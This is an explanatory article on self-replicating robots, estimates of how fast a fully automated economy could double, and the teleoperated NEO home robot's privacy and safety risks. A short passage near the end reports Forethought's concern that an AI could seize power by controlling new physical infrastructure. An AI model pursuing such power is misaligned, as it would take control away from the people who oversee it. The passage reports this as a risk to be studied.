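The symbol $\simeq$ means that two networks have the same pattern of connections, regardless of which module is in each position, and $|V(G)|$ is the number of modules in a network. For the seal, both robots must end up with five modules connected in the seal pattern. The attempt would fail if either robot had a missing module or a misplaced flipper.

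A robot can meet this condition without being a proper copy. The five new modules have the same connections when lying flat as when folded into a seal. The condition also doesn't require the motors to work, so driving the offspring around was a useful extra check.

A second formula, the provenance index, records where the modules ended up:

$$\sigma = \frac{|V(G_p) \cap \mathcal{O}| + |V(G_o) \cap \mathcal{E}|}{2n}$$

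Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of modules the parent started with and $\mathcal{E}$ is the set it collected. The numerator adds the original modules still in the parent to the collected modules in the offspring. For the seal, the index is (5 + 5)/10 = 1. If the parent had given two of its original modules to the offspring and kept two collected ones, the index would have been (3 + 3)/10 = 0.6. A lower index doesn't mean a worse copy, since the modules are interchangeable.

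The Financial Times' *Can we make robots that eat other robots?* describes a simpler version that the group tested earlier in 2026. Eight triangular modules joined into a flat snake, which split into two halves that folded into tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces). Self-assembly seems a better name for this than reproduction, the newspaper's term, because there was no parent at the start. The seal experiment is an advance because it began with a complete robot, which remained intact.

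### How much the robot did by itself

The experiment shows that the hardware can carry out every physical step. This is difficult because the magnets have to hold ten modules together during folding and then separate in the right place when the motors pull.

The robot made almost none of the decisions. The operator found the modules, chose the route to each one and judged by eye whether it had attached. The robot had no sensor to confirm attachment.

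Zhang and colleagues report one successful demonstration with each body, which shows that the task is possible but not how often attempts fail.

People had also built the modules in advance, so the robot's closure was close to zero. The spare modules came with their own controllers, and the parent did not copy any program into them. In von Neumann's scheme, the parent passes on a description of itself, but here the plan for the offspring came from the operator and the stored folding and separation routines. If someone improved the parent's program, its offspring would not inherit the improvement, so these robots could not evolve without outside help.

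Finally, nobody has tested whether an offspring can become a parent. It has the same hardware and shape as its parent, so there is no obvious reason why it couldn't. A self-replicating machine must make copies that can also replicate, so although the seal has copied its structure, it won't fully meet that definition until one of its copies does the same. Zhang and colleagues plan to test a second generation, repeat the experiment many times and replace the operator with sensors and software.

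### Earlier machines that copied themselves

People have built devices like this since the 1950s. The chemist Homer Jacobson used a model railway, according to the Financial Times. A short train sat on a siding and switched the tracks to select passing cars, which formed a second train in the same order. Lionel Penrose and his son Roger used plywood shapes. When they shook a sack containing loose shapes and a linked "seed", other pieces clicked together in the same arrangement as the seed.

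The best-known robotic example is from Cornell University, where Hod Lipson, who now leads the Columbia lab, worked at the time. *Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes robots made of cubes about 10 cm wide. Each cube contains a motor, electromagnets and the complete program for replication, and its two halves swivel against each other. According to Cornell's announcement, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), a tower of four cubes copied itself by bending over to put its top cube on the table, then stacking new cubes on that one. The growing copy helped by standing itself up. The cubes drew power from the table, and people had to keep putting new cubes within reach.

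This robot needed no one to steer it, so in that respect it was more autonomous than the seal built two decades later. But its surroundings were much more orderly. It followed a fixed sequence of movements and relied on each cube being in the expected place, while the seal's modules lay scattered.

According to Weiss in *Science News*, Gregory Chirikjian, then at Johns Hopkins University, objected that the Cornell robot put together complex parts in a trivial way, and said it would be more impressive to build something complex from simpler parts. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, then presented a robot that assembled six relatively simple subsystems into an exact working replica of itself, in surroundings partly structured to help it.

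Xenobots, clusters of living frog cells, have come closest to sustained replication. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) put 12 of them in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the clusters swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Over five days, piles of at least 50 cells could grow into new swimming clusters. No offspring formed in dishes without parents, so the parents' movement was essential.

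The offspring got smaller with each generation until they could no longer swim. Four of the five trials with ordinary round clusters lasted one generation, and the fifth lasted two. Kriegman and colleagues then used an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best, to look for a better shape. It found a C shape that collected cells more effectively, and real clusters cut to this shape started lines of up to four generations. However, their offspring were round, so they did not inherit the improved shape.

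Columbia's previous project used motorised bars with magnets at both ends. Each bar weighs 280 grams and extends from 28 to 43 cm. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) showed that six loose bars could join up and fold into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster on a downhill slope. It could also drop a bar with a flat battery and replace it.

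In another experiment, one of these seven-bar robots stood on a raised platform, lowered its stick through a slot and lifted a flat set of bars so that they could form a tetrahedron. After the last change to the set-up, this worked in three of ten attempts. The failures came from operator errors, low batteries and lost wireless connections, which could also affect the seal. Strictly, the helper didn't copy itself, because the new robot had only six bars and would still have needed to find a seventh to use as a walking stick.

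Whether any of these demonstrations counts as self-replication depends on the definition. In *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (Zyga, 2007), Zykov said he saw no clear boundary between what counts and what doesn't. He would give more credit if the copy was close, if the machine needed little outside help, and if it was much more complex than its parts. The table compares the demonstrations.

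| Demonstration | Parts supplied | Human help | Generations of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zykov and colleagues, 2005 | Motorised cubes with the program inside | People supplied cubes at fixed points; the robot followed a stored program | One |
| Lee and Chirikjian, 2007 | Six simpler subsystems | People prepared partly structured surroundings | One |
| Kriegman and colleagues, 2021 | Loose frog stem cells | People moved offspring to new dishes with fresh cells | One or two; up to four with the C shape |
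| Wyder and colleagues, 2025 | Motorised bars | An operator controlled the robots | One, but without the seventh bar |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Motorised triangular modules | An operator steered the collection and started the separation | One |

### Why simpler parts make a stronger claim

If a robot clicks two finished halves together, the factory that made the halves has done nearly all the work. Lee and Chirikjian devised a measure of this, the degree of replication, and developed it further with a colleague in 2008. Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, gives its simplest form:

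$$\text{degree of self-replication} = \frac{\text{complexity of the whole system}}{\text{complexity of a part}}$$

When the parts differ, Chirikjian recommends using the most complex one. A part's complexity could mean the number of components in it, the energy needed to make it, or the length of the program needed to produce it.

By a simple count of components, a seal is five times as complex as one of its modules, so it scores 5. The trilobite scores 3 and the Cornell tower scores 4. The parts inside a module don't affect the score, because the robot receives each module ready-made.

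Suppose that the seal also had to assemble its modules, and that each module had a complexity of 100 and its most complex component, the controller, had a complexity of 40. The seal would score 500/40 = 12.5. If it could also make its own controllers, and the next most complex component was a motor with a complexity of 10, it would score 50. The finished robot is the same in each case, but the score rises because the robot does more of the work of making it.

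Chirikjian estimates that robots so far might score in the tens or hundreds, while a bacterium might score in the millions because it builds itself from molecules such as amino acids. The seal's score under the simple count is lower than his estimate for robots, but other measures of complexity could raise it by counting what the modules can do only in combination.

Microprocessors are a particular obstacle, so Chirikjian's lab tried leaving them out. *Robotic Self-Replication in a Structured Environment without Computer Control* (Eno, Mace and colleagues, 2007) describes a robot built without them.

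The ratio can mislead when used to compare different machines. A robot made of 100 Columbia modules would score 100 even though each module is itself a small robot. Xenobots show the same problem. A cluster of 3,000 cells would score 3,000 if each cell counted as one part, but the cells are already alive and do the hardest work themselves, by sticking together and growing the tiny hairs that let the cluster swim. Lee and Chirikjian also count the connections between subsystems and the active elements in each subsystem. The second count helps show how much of a robot was supplied ready-made.

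Chirikjian points out that parts in a neat row are much easier to assemble than parts lying at random, and that symmetrical parts help because there are fewer wrong ways to attach them. Columbia's modules benefit from this symmetry. They were scattered, which should make the task harder, but the operator dealt with that difficulty.

Starting from simpler parts has a drawback, because a machine that can process raw materials is usually more complex and so has more of itself to copy. Like the NASA team, Chirikjian suggests importing computers and other components that are light but hard to make. He also considers this safer. The seal, for instance, can't make more copies of itself than its supply of modules allows.

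### Little skill beyond copying

Cornell's announcement described its robot as having "no useful function except to self-replicate". The seal can walk, turn and attach itself to other modules, but it isn't much more useful, because it has no hands and has not learned any tasks. In 2000, Mark Yim, who runs a modular robotics lab at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote that such robots promised to be versatile, cheap and reliable. In 2026, he told the Financial Times: "They can't do anything, they're super expensive and they break all the time."

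Their designers hope they will become versatile by changing shape. Zykov imagined a spacecraft carrying spare cubes that could form whatever robot an unexpected problem required. Such a system would do general-purpose work by forming a new body for each job instead of learning new skills for the same body. The Columbia modules can already form two bodies, but neither does useful work.

The household robot Figure 03, by contrast, can fold towels in a home it has never seen, but it can't build a copy of itself.

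## Robots that make robots: estimates for a fully automated industry

At the robot maker FANUC's plant in Japan, scripted arms reportedly build a new robot every 80 seconds. If the plant never stopped, it would make about 390,000 robots a year, nearly two-thirds of the industrial robots installed worldwide each year. FANUC has several large competitors, so the plant presumably doesn't keep up that pace all year.

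People still design the robots, write the scripts and fix the line when it jams. Other companies supply metal, bearings, chips and electricity. An industry that copied itself would need machines for all of this work, from digging ore to putting up factory walls. The mines, power stations, factories and robots would together produce more of themselves, though no single robot would copy itself.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Davidson and Hadshar, uses "self-replicating robots" as shorthand for a collection of machines like this. An "industrial explosion" is the rapid growth that could follow once robot factories build more robot factories.

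### Optimus as a von Neumann machine

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, went further in February 2026, predicting that the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, would become the first von Neumann machine and could build a civilisation by itself on any suitable planet, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates Tesla Optimus’ most sci-fi potential yet*.

Optimus is at a much earlier stage than that. Tesla started production in Fremont, California, in October 2026. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla has published neither a price nor the number of robots made, and that the first ones will collect training data before they do productive work in Tesla's factories. According to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026), Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, a rate of about a million a year. At Tesla's annual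 meeting in December, he said he expected a useful robot, made at scale, around the last quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage*.

Each Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and the weakest part of the supply chain limits how many robots Tesla can make, according to 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. The hands are the hardest component, partly because they need custom gears.

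Musk also says that Tesla makes almost all the equipment that produces Optimus, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This is a step towards closure, because a replicating industry has to make its own production machines. But Tesla relies on its staff and suppliers to make that equipment. On another planet, Optimus would also need mines, refineries and chip plants. The von Neumann machine would then be the whole settlement, with Optimus as one component.

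Alex Gajewski of Pantograph makes a more modest forecast, that a robot will assemble others of its kind within two years. According to the Hindustan Times, he reasons that once a robot can reliably perform individual acts of dexterity, AI that can chain them into complex tasks will already be available. He is probably right about the chaining, but reliability is hard to achieve. If a robot had to fit 10,000 parts, fitted each one correctly 99.99% of the time and never noticed a mistake, only 37% of the robots it built would be free of errors. Using ready-made sub-assemblies would reduce the number of steps, but suppliers would then be doing more of the work.

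FANUC has already automated final assembly with scripts. A robot that could assemble other robots of its kind without a specially designed production line would matter mainly because it could probably do other jobs too, such as repairing a pump at a refinery.

### How long a robot takes to pay for another

Forethought offers two rough estimates of how fast robots could multiply. The simpler one imagines humanoids that can do any physical job and cost about as much as today's. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night puts in three times the hours, and Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI control makes it twice as productive as an average worker. It therefore does $240,000 of work a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in

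$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years},$$

or five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar calculation, in which a robot works five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week, and gets six months.

Davidson and Hadshar explain why the number of robots would take longer than this to double. The $100,000 includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the manufacturer spreads the cost of buildings and machines over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled in a year, the number of factories would have to double too, and each robot's share of the factory cost would be about ten times as high. If doubling took two years, the share would be five times as high.

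For example, suppose that half of the $100,000 pays for the use of the factory (an invented share). The doubling time $T$, in years, then has to satisfy

$$240{,}000\,T = 50{,}000 + 50{,}000 \times \frac{10}{T}$$

The left side is what a robot earns in that time, and the right side is what a new robot costs. The solution is about 1.55 years, or 19 months. If the factory accounted for the whole price, the answer would be about two years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years, and think that cheap AI planning could reduce this to a year or less. Elsewhere in the note, which they describe as rough, they write "a few years", so the estimate is very approximate.

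The average price of a Unitree humanoid has already fallen 72%, from 2023 to 2025, when it was 166,400 yuan (about $23,000), according to the Hindustan Times. However, no such robot can do $240,000 of work a year.

A deeper problem with valuing robots' work at today's wages is that the first thousand capable robots could earn those wages, but a hundred million would compete with one another and drive the price of labour down. A short payback period also doesn't imply a short doubling time. In Binder's estimate, a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, but the automated economy takes about a year to double.

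Forethought's other method compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Forethought lists US manufacturing's 2022 output as "$2.6bn" and its capital as "$5.4bn". These figures must be in trillions, because official data put all private equipment and structures in the US at about $27 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that superhuman AI management could cut this by a factor of two to four.

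This method avoids the question of wages, but it leaves out most of the supply chain. Manufacturers buy ore, electricity and buildings from other industries, which need their own machines, and all of those would have to double too.

### Input-output analysis in two industries

Input-output analysis covers the whole supply chain. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and his projection was within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder.

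A small invented economy shows how it works. It has 100 identical robots and two industries, steelmaking and robot building. In a year, one robot can make 4 tonnes of steel or build 2 new robots, each of which requires 2 tonnes of steel.

| Industry | Robots at work | Steel | New robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelmaking | 50 | 200 tonnes made | 0 |
| Robot building | 50 | 200 tonnes used | 100 |

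At the end of the year there are 200 robots, so the stock has doubled. This growth depends on how the robots are split between the industries. If 80 robots built robots and only 20 made steel, there would be 80 tonnes of steel, enough for just 40 new robots.

The example also shows why labour limits growth today. If every robot needed a human supervisor and there were only 100 people, the second hundred robots would stand idle, so nobody would build them. If robots needed no supervisors, the doubling could continue.

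John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest possible growth for any number of industries. The task, described in *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012), is to set each industry's level of activity so that the output of every good is at least $\rho$ times the amount used as input, with $\rho$ as large as possible. In the example, $\rho$ is 2. Later theorems showed that for long-run growth, an economy should spend most of its time near this fastest-growing mix of industries, even if the ultimate aim is to produce something else.

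*The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's technical series on his estimate, uses a version of this model. If the economy reinvests everything it can, the balance is

$$x = Ax + gKx + Dx$$

where $x$ lists the yearly output of each industry. $Ax$ is the part that other industries use up, such as the steel. $K$ records how much equipment each unit of yearly output requires, so $gKx$ is the new equipment needed to grow at rate $g$. $Dx$ replaces equipment that wears out, which the example ignores.

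For the robots in the example, the equation becomes

$$100 = g\,(0.25 \times 200 + 0.5 \times 100),$$

so $g = 1$ per year. The doubling time is $\ln 2 / g$, or just over eight months. It is shorter than the year in the example because the formula assumes that each new robot starts work immediately instead of waiting for the end of the year.

### A doubling every year

Binder used US tables from 2017, the latest at this level of detail, which cover 402 industries. (The technical version uses 398, because the calculation needs categories that the tables list both as products and as industries.) Binder assumed that robots and data centres replaced all the workers and that every industry otherwise kept its 2017 methods. The resulting economy could double its physical output about once a year.

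The table shows how the doubling time changes as *The AI Industrial Explosion* adds more realistic assumptions. Each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Doubling time at today's operating hours | Doubling time when working round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fossil fuels become more costly | 16 months | 12 months |
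| Building and delivery take time | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

The right-hand column allows for maintenance stops. If the machines never stopped, the figure with delays would be 9 months, and Binder expects the figure for an automated economy to be between 9 and 14 months.

Consumption makes the biggest difference. The last row uses one standard economic model of saving. In the article, Binder instead assumes that the economy reinvests half its output, and gets a doubling time of 20 months. Similarly, if 50 of the 100 robots in the small economy above cooked, cleaned or did other work for people, the other 50 could add only 50 robots in a year, and the stock would double in just over 20 months.

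In this fast-growing economy, construction accounts for 19.5% of output and machinery for 17.1%, compared with 4.7% and 1.1% in the US today. Robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%, so robots that can assemble other robots would automate a very small part of what has to be copied. If robots cost ten times as much and computing needs were ten times as high, an economy working round the clock would still double in about a year and a half.

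Today's US economy has a much larger share of services and consumer goods, so it couldn't start doubling every year as soon as AGI arrived. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and then another two to double again.

The fastest growth on record was much slower than this estimate. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its peak, and that China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year from 2004 to 2007. Those rates correspond to doubling times of more than five years. The estimate goes far beyond experience, but these rates don't refute it, because neither country could manufacture workers.

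### Is every important job automated?

Some economists doubt that growth could be so fast even if AI became very capable. Jones and Tonetti model an economy with "weak links", in which every task is essential. For example, a factory with perfect robots still can't open while it waits for a human inspector. Even unlimited output of the automated tasks would leave total output finite, because the remaining tasks would limit it.

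Binder replies that people who lose other jobs can do the remaining ones. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and he expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then.

This works best if almost anyone can do the remaining tasks. It works less well if they require, for example, ten years' experience of tuning the machines that make chips, because most people who had lost other jobs couldn't do them. So the number of people who can do each remaining task matters as much as the number of remaining tasks.

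FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* criticises the theory behind such forecasts, including Davidson's earlier work. Many of them use an "AK" model:

$$Y = AK$$

Output is $Y = AK$, where $K$ is capital and $A$ is a constant, so the millionth machine adds as much as the first. In ordinary economies, extra capital brings diminishing returns, since a single driver gains little from a second digger.

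The usual answer is that an automated economy makes the drivers too. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) sets out the mathematics. If reinvestment can increase every input, and doubling all of them exactly doubles output, growth is exponential. If doubling them more than doubles output, growth keeps accelerating. If some important input can't increase, growth can slow down. The AK model is therefore reasonable for a fully automated economy until it runs short of something it can't make, perhaps land, ore or chips.

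### Materials, chips and power

Metals would probably not stop the growth soon. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of machines and buildings would take about as much copper again. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners in an economy ten times as large would dig ore with about 0.15% copper, compared with roughly 0.5% today, and would need about three times as much equipment per tonne of metal. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is only about 1% of output.

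Oil is scarcer, and growing the economy fourfold would use up most of the recoverable reserves. Burning coal instead would be disastrous for the climate. Not counting construction delays, an economy working round the clock would double in about 11 months on fossil fuels, 17 on nuclear power, and 18 on solar panels and batteries. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. A reader objected that this isn't nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the real doubling time is probably longer.

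Another reader raised a more serious worry, arguing that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is so complex and its equipment takes so long to make. Binder doubts this, since chips make up a small share of the capital needed, but he acknowledges that the bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry in his tables. Even with that small share, a chip shortage could halt production if nothing can replace the chips. The NASA team had a similar problem with its lunar factory, where missing parts could halt production even if they weighed very little.

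### Old methods and new delays

The assumption that methods stay the same probably makes the estimated growth too slow. *The AI Industrial Explosion* drops this assumption in the series' third part and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that only human workers need, such as offices and drivers' cabs. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would also help, because building a machine to last 30 years is wasteful if the economy outgrows it within five.

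With cheap robot labour, some old production methods would be better than modern ones. For example, a 1947 steel mill could be a better choice than a 2017 mill because it needs many workers but little equipment. Over the past 70 years, US manufacturers have replaced workers with expensive equipment. This made sense when wages were high, but it more than halved the growth rate that the economy could reach if labour were free.

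The faster the growth, the more delays matter. Suppose that one unit of capital produces $a$ new units a year, and each new unit takes $\tau$ years to start working. The growth rate $g$ then satisfies

$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With $a = 1$, as in the two-industry example, the economy doubles in about 8 months without a delay and 12 months with a half-year delay. If better methods raised $a$ to 2, the doubling time would fall to about 4 months without a delay, but only to about 7 months with the half-year delay.

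Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Even if new buildings took two years to become productive, the economy in Binder's first calculation would double in about 17 months, as long as equipment arrived without delay.

The four-to-eight-month estimate, however, assumes that AGI removes all the time projects spend waiting for regulators. This is a very strong assumption, because AGI could write a planning application in minutes, but a council might still take a year to decide on it.

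### Would people allow it?

Anyone who expects institutions to set the pace of change will find this the weakest part of the argument. Better robots don't make it faster to get a site, a licence and a grid connection for a power station, or to resolve any court case its neighbours bring.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but thinks stopping deployment would be very hard. If one US state banned the robots, its neighbours could collect the profits. If the US held back and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both held back, they would have to keep the technology from every other country.

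That is a good argument against a permanent ban, but it doesn't show that growth would come close to the maximum. A country that welcomed the robots would still need advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and those companies' home governments could restrict exports. Governments have also tolerated slow planning systems for decades, even though these have made their countries poorer.

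Consumer demand could also limit growth. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day. Other readers replied that factories can keep growing without consumers if their owners want something else, and gave an arms race as an example. Binder also expects competition to encourage saving. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the other's production after two years.

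Many economists expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. One well-known analysis by a Nobel laureate estimated that AI would add about 1% to US output over a decade. Binder objects that the analysis essentially assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023, and AI has improved since then. But someone can accept all of Binder's calculations and still expect slow growth if they doubt that machines will automate every important job within the next few decades.

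In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) thinks Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. That seems fair. The tables are good evidence about how quickly machines could reproduce if they needed no people, but they contain no information about whether robots will be able to repair a smelter or whether a government will let them.

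Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought also speculate that, in the much longer term, the number of robots could double every few days or weeks. If robots get cheaper as production grows, each doubling could take less time than the one before. They note that fruit flies, which have simple brains, can double in number in days. This projection is much less reliable than the estimate of a year or two because it extends cost trends over a billionfold increase in the number of robots. The comparison with fruit flies also leaves out the infrastructure a robot industry would have to build, such as power stations.

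### Who would control the machines

Binder worries mainly about military and political power. An automated economy could produce drones and shells without defence workers, and would need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. A small country with such an economy could become stronger than a much larger country without one. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start can produce four times as much as its rival.

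The same change could weaken citizens' power over their governments. Rulers have always needed people to pay taxes and fight, which gave rulers a reason to listen to them. Binder compares a fully automated state with an oil state, whose rulers can live off oil revenue and ignore the public. He doesn't think this is inevitable, since the machines could build houses and hospitals just as well as weapons.

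Forethought shares the concern about military advantage and adds the risk that AI itself could seize power. Many of the ways an AI might do so depend on it controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make that danger arrive sooner. More power stations and chip plants would also speed up the development of AI.

Neither Binder nor Forethought warns of a machine that escapes and copies itself in the wild, as grey goo would. Mines and factories are large and easy to find, so people could cut off their power or supplies much more easily than hunt down microscopic replicators. But the government or company that controls them might not want to stop them.

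## 1X NEO: a home robot with remote human operators

People can already reserve NEO, a humanoid home robot from the Californian company 1X, with a $200 deposit. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and wears a washable knitted suit. If its software can't do a chore, a 1X employee can control it remotely using a virtual-reality headset. Buyers therefore have to accept that the robot can fall over and that a stranger can sometimes look around their home.

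### What 1X promised and what has arrived

Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced the robot in *NEO Home Robot* on 28 October 2025. It would cost $20,000 with delivery in 2026, or $499 a month with later delivery. They wrote that from the first day it would open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off the lights, and that it would fold laundry and tidy shelves at the click of a button. 1X promises less on its order page, where it offers early owners "basic autonomy", such as answering the door, and gives laundry as an example of a job for "Expert Mode", its name for remote help.

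Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO around the time of the launch. It did nothing autonomously during her demonstration, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that even with a person controlling it, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, told Stern that NEO would do most household tasks autonomously by the time it shipped, though the quality would vary.

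In January 2026, 1X introduced a model that generates a short video of how a task should look and then turns the video into movements. 1X claimed that NEO could now act "across countless scenarios". The company's videos show NEO watering plants and scrubbing a plate, but SMARTmania reports that the robot struggled to pour and needed 12 seconds of computing for every 5 seconds of movement.

Production began in Hayward, California, in April. 1X (2026) put the factory's capacity at 10,000 robots a year and said it had sold out its first year's production in five days. These were reservations, though, since customers had paid only a refundable deposit. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), the deposit buys a place on a waiting list with no promised date, and the published specifications are not a warranty.

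The first robots went to 1X's laboratory and to employees' homes. On 3 November 2026, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming", and Børnich was promising home deliveries before the end of the year. Some employees were using defective NEO heads without bodies to control their televisions. Until customers have the robot, nearly all evidence about how it behaves in a home comes from 1X.

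### Three people or programs at the controls

| Who controls NEO | When | Who can see the home |
|---|---|---|
| Its own software | By default | No operator, but the robot sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers |
| A 1X employee in the US | During a session that the owner has booked and approved | The employee, though 1X promises to blur people |
| The owner | From anywhere, with a phone and a VR headset | The owner |

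During a single load of laundry, the software might walk NEO to the basket, an employee might fold the shirts, and the owner might take over from the office to put them away. On FAI's scale, the control system would drop to non-autonomous whenever a person took over. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* calls NEO under human control "a very high-tech puppet", though it would presumably still be a robot under ISO's definition.

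Changes of control between the employee and the software matter most when something breaks. If NEO drops a vase just after the employee hands control back, either could have caused the bad grip. 1X would need a precise log of who was in control to work out what happened, and a court might need it to decide who is liable.

### What the operator sees and what 1X keeps

The operator looks through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. Lights on the head change colour during a session, so people in the room can tell that someone is watching. Owners can also mark no-go zones. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes these as places NEO can't enter under remote control, while The Robot Report describes them as places it will never go. If the second account is right, an owner who marks the bathroom as a no-go zone for privacy can't have NEO clean it.

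Blurring people leaves a lot visible, including letters on the table and medicines by the bed. It also doesn't solve the problem of consent, because the owner can agree to a session but a visiting friend or babysitter may not know what the coloured lights mean.

1X trains its models on recordings of real chores. Børnich told Stern that anyone who buys NEO in 2026 accepts a "social contract" to share data, because 1X can't improve the robot without it. But 1X's written position is that owners can opt out, that NEO works without sharing, and that the company neither sells the data nor builds profiles from it. Opting out late may achieve little, because training a model on someone's data is "virtually impossible to completely unwind", according to McGee, a privacy lawyer quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*.

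1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, covers names, payments and website visits. It doesn't mention robot cameras or operators, even though customers had to consent to it to pre-order. 1X may well give owners a fuller policy at the time of sale.

Similar recordings have leaked before. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed testers' homes to train an AI. Gig workers in Venezuela who labelled objects in the pictures shared some of them, including one of a woman on the toilet, in closed social media groups. The testers had agreed to the data collection, and both iRobot, which makes the Roomba, and the labelling company said the sharing broke their contracts. 1X's operators are its own employees, which should make them easier to supervise. But controls on live sessions would not have prevented the Roomba leak, because it came from people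 who handled the data afterwards.

### Falls, and why the off switch doesn't help

NEO stands on two legs and stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its motors. A conventional robot arm, by contrast, has brakes that hold it in place when the power goes off.

Engineers can stop a machine in three ways, none of which suits a balancing robot very well. They can cut the power at once, but then the robot collapses. They can have it sit or kneel before cutting the power, but this takes time and requires the software to work. Or they can halt its movement and leave the power on, which keeps the robot standing but leaves the motors under the control of the software that may have caused the problem.

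A simple model shows how hard a fall could be. If a rigid pole of length $L$ topples from upright without its foot slipping, its top hits the floor at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pole of NEO's height, this is 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h. A robot that bends its knees or puts out a foot would land more gently. The speed doesn't depend on weight, but the energy does. NEO would fall with about 250 joules, compared with about 530 for a 66 kg humanoid of average height, so its lightness is a real advantage. It can also carry 25 kg, however, which would nearly double the weight that comes down.

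A robot falls in about a second, too fast for a remote operator to prevent it. An operator can also cause a fall. According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a Tesla robot collapsed on camera in December 2025 after its operator apparently disconnected. That explanation is an inference from the video.

Wear could also cause falls. NEO's motors pull on synthetic tendons, which 1X rates for 2 million cycles at normal load and 100,000 at three times that load. If NEO walked for an hour a day, taking 3,000 strides, and each stride counted as one cycle, a leg tendon would reach 2 million cycles in under two years. 1X promises to replace tendons within a day, but replacing them before they snap would be safer.

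### Blows and trapped fingers

1X has taken this hazard seriously in the design. The body is soft, covers over the joints keep fingers out, and the tendons limit how much force the robot can exert by accident. 1X also gives a figure of less than 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash tests:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1,t_2}\left[(t_2-t_1)\left(\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right)^{2.5}\right]$$

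Here $a(t)$ is the head's acceleration in multiples of $g$, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the start and end of the interval that gives the highest score. US car safety rules allow up to 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for a one-year-old dummy. 1X's figure of 250 is well below both limits, but 1X doesn't describe the test. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres per second, so the figure would be reassuring if 1X measured a blow at that speed, but much less so if it measured a gentle bump. The criterion also applies only to blows to the head, not to other injuries, such as those to a chest pinned under a fallen robot.

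A lawsuit against Figure has drawn attention to the same hazard in stronger machines. In November 2025 the company's former head of product safety sued over his dismissal, alleging that it came after he warned that Figure's robots could fracture a skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel fridge door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

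### Heat, water and children

Børnich has said that NEO won't pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy, and 1X will block cooking at first. These limits are sensible, but the robot has to recognise a hazard to avoid it, and a mug of hot tea looks much like a mug of cold tea. 1X's January videos also showed NEO ironing a shirt, which involves holding a hot object. The company will need to tell owners exactly what NEO will and won't handle now.

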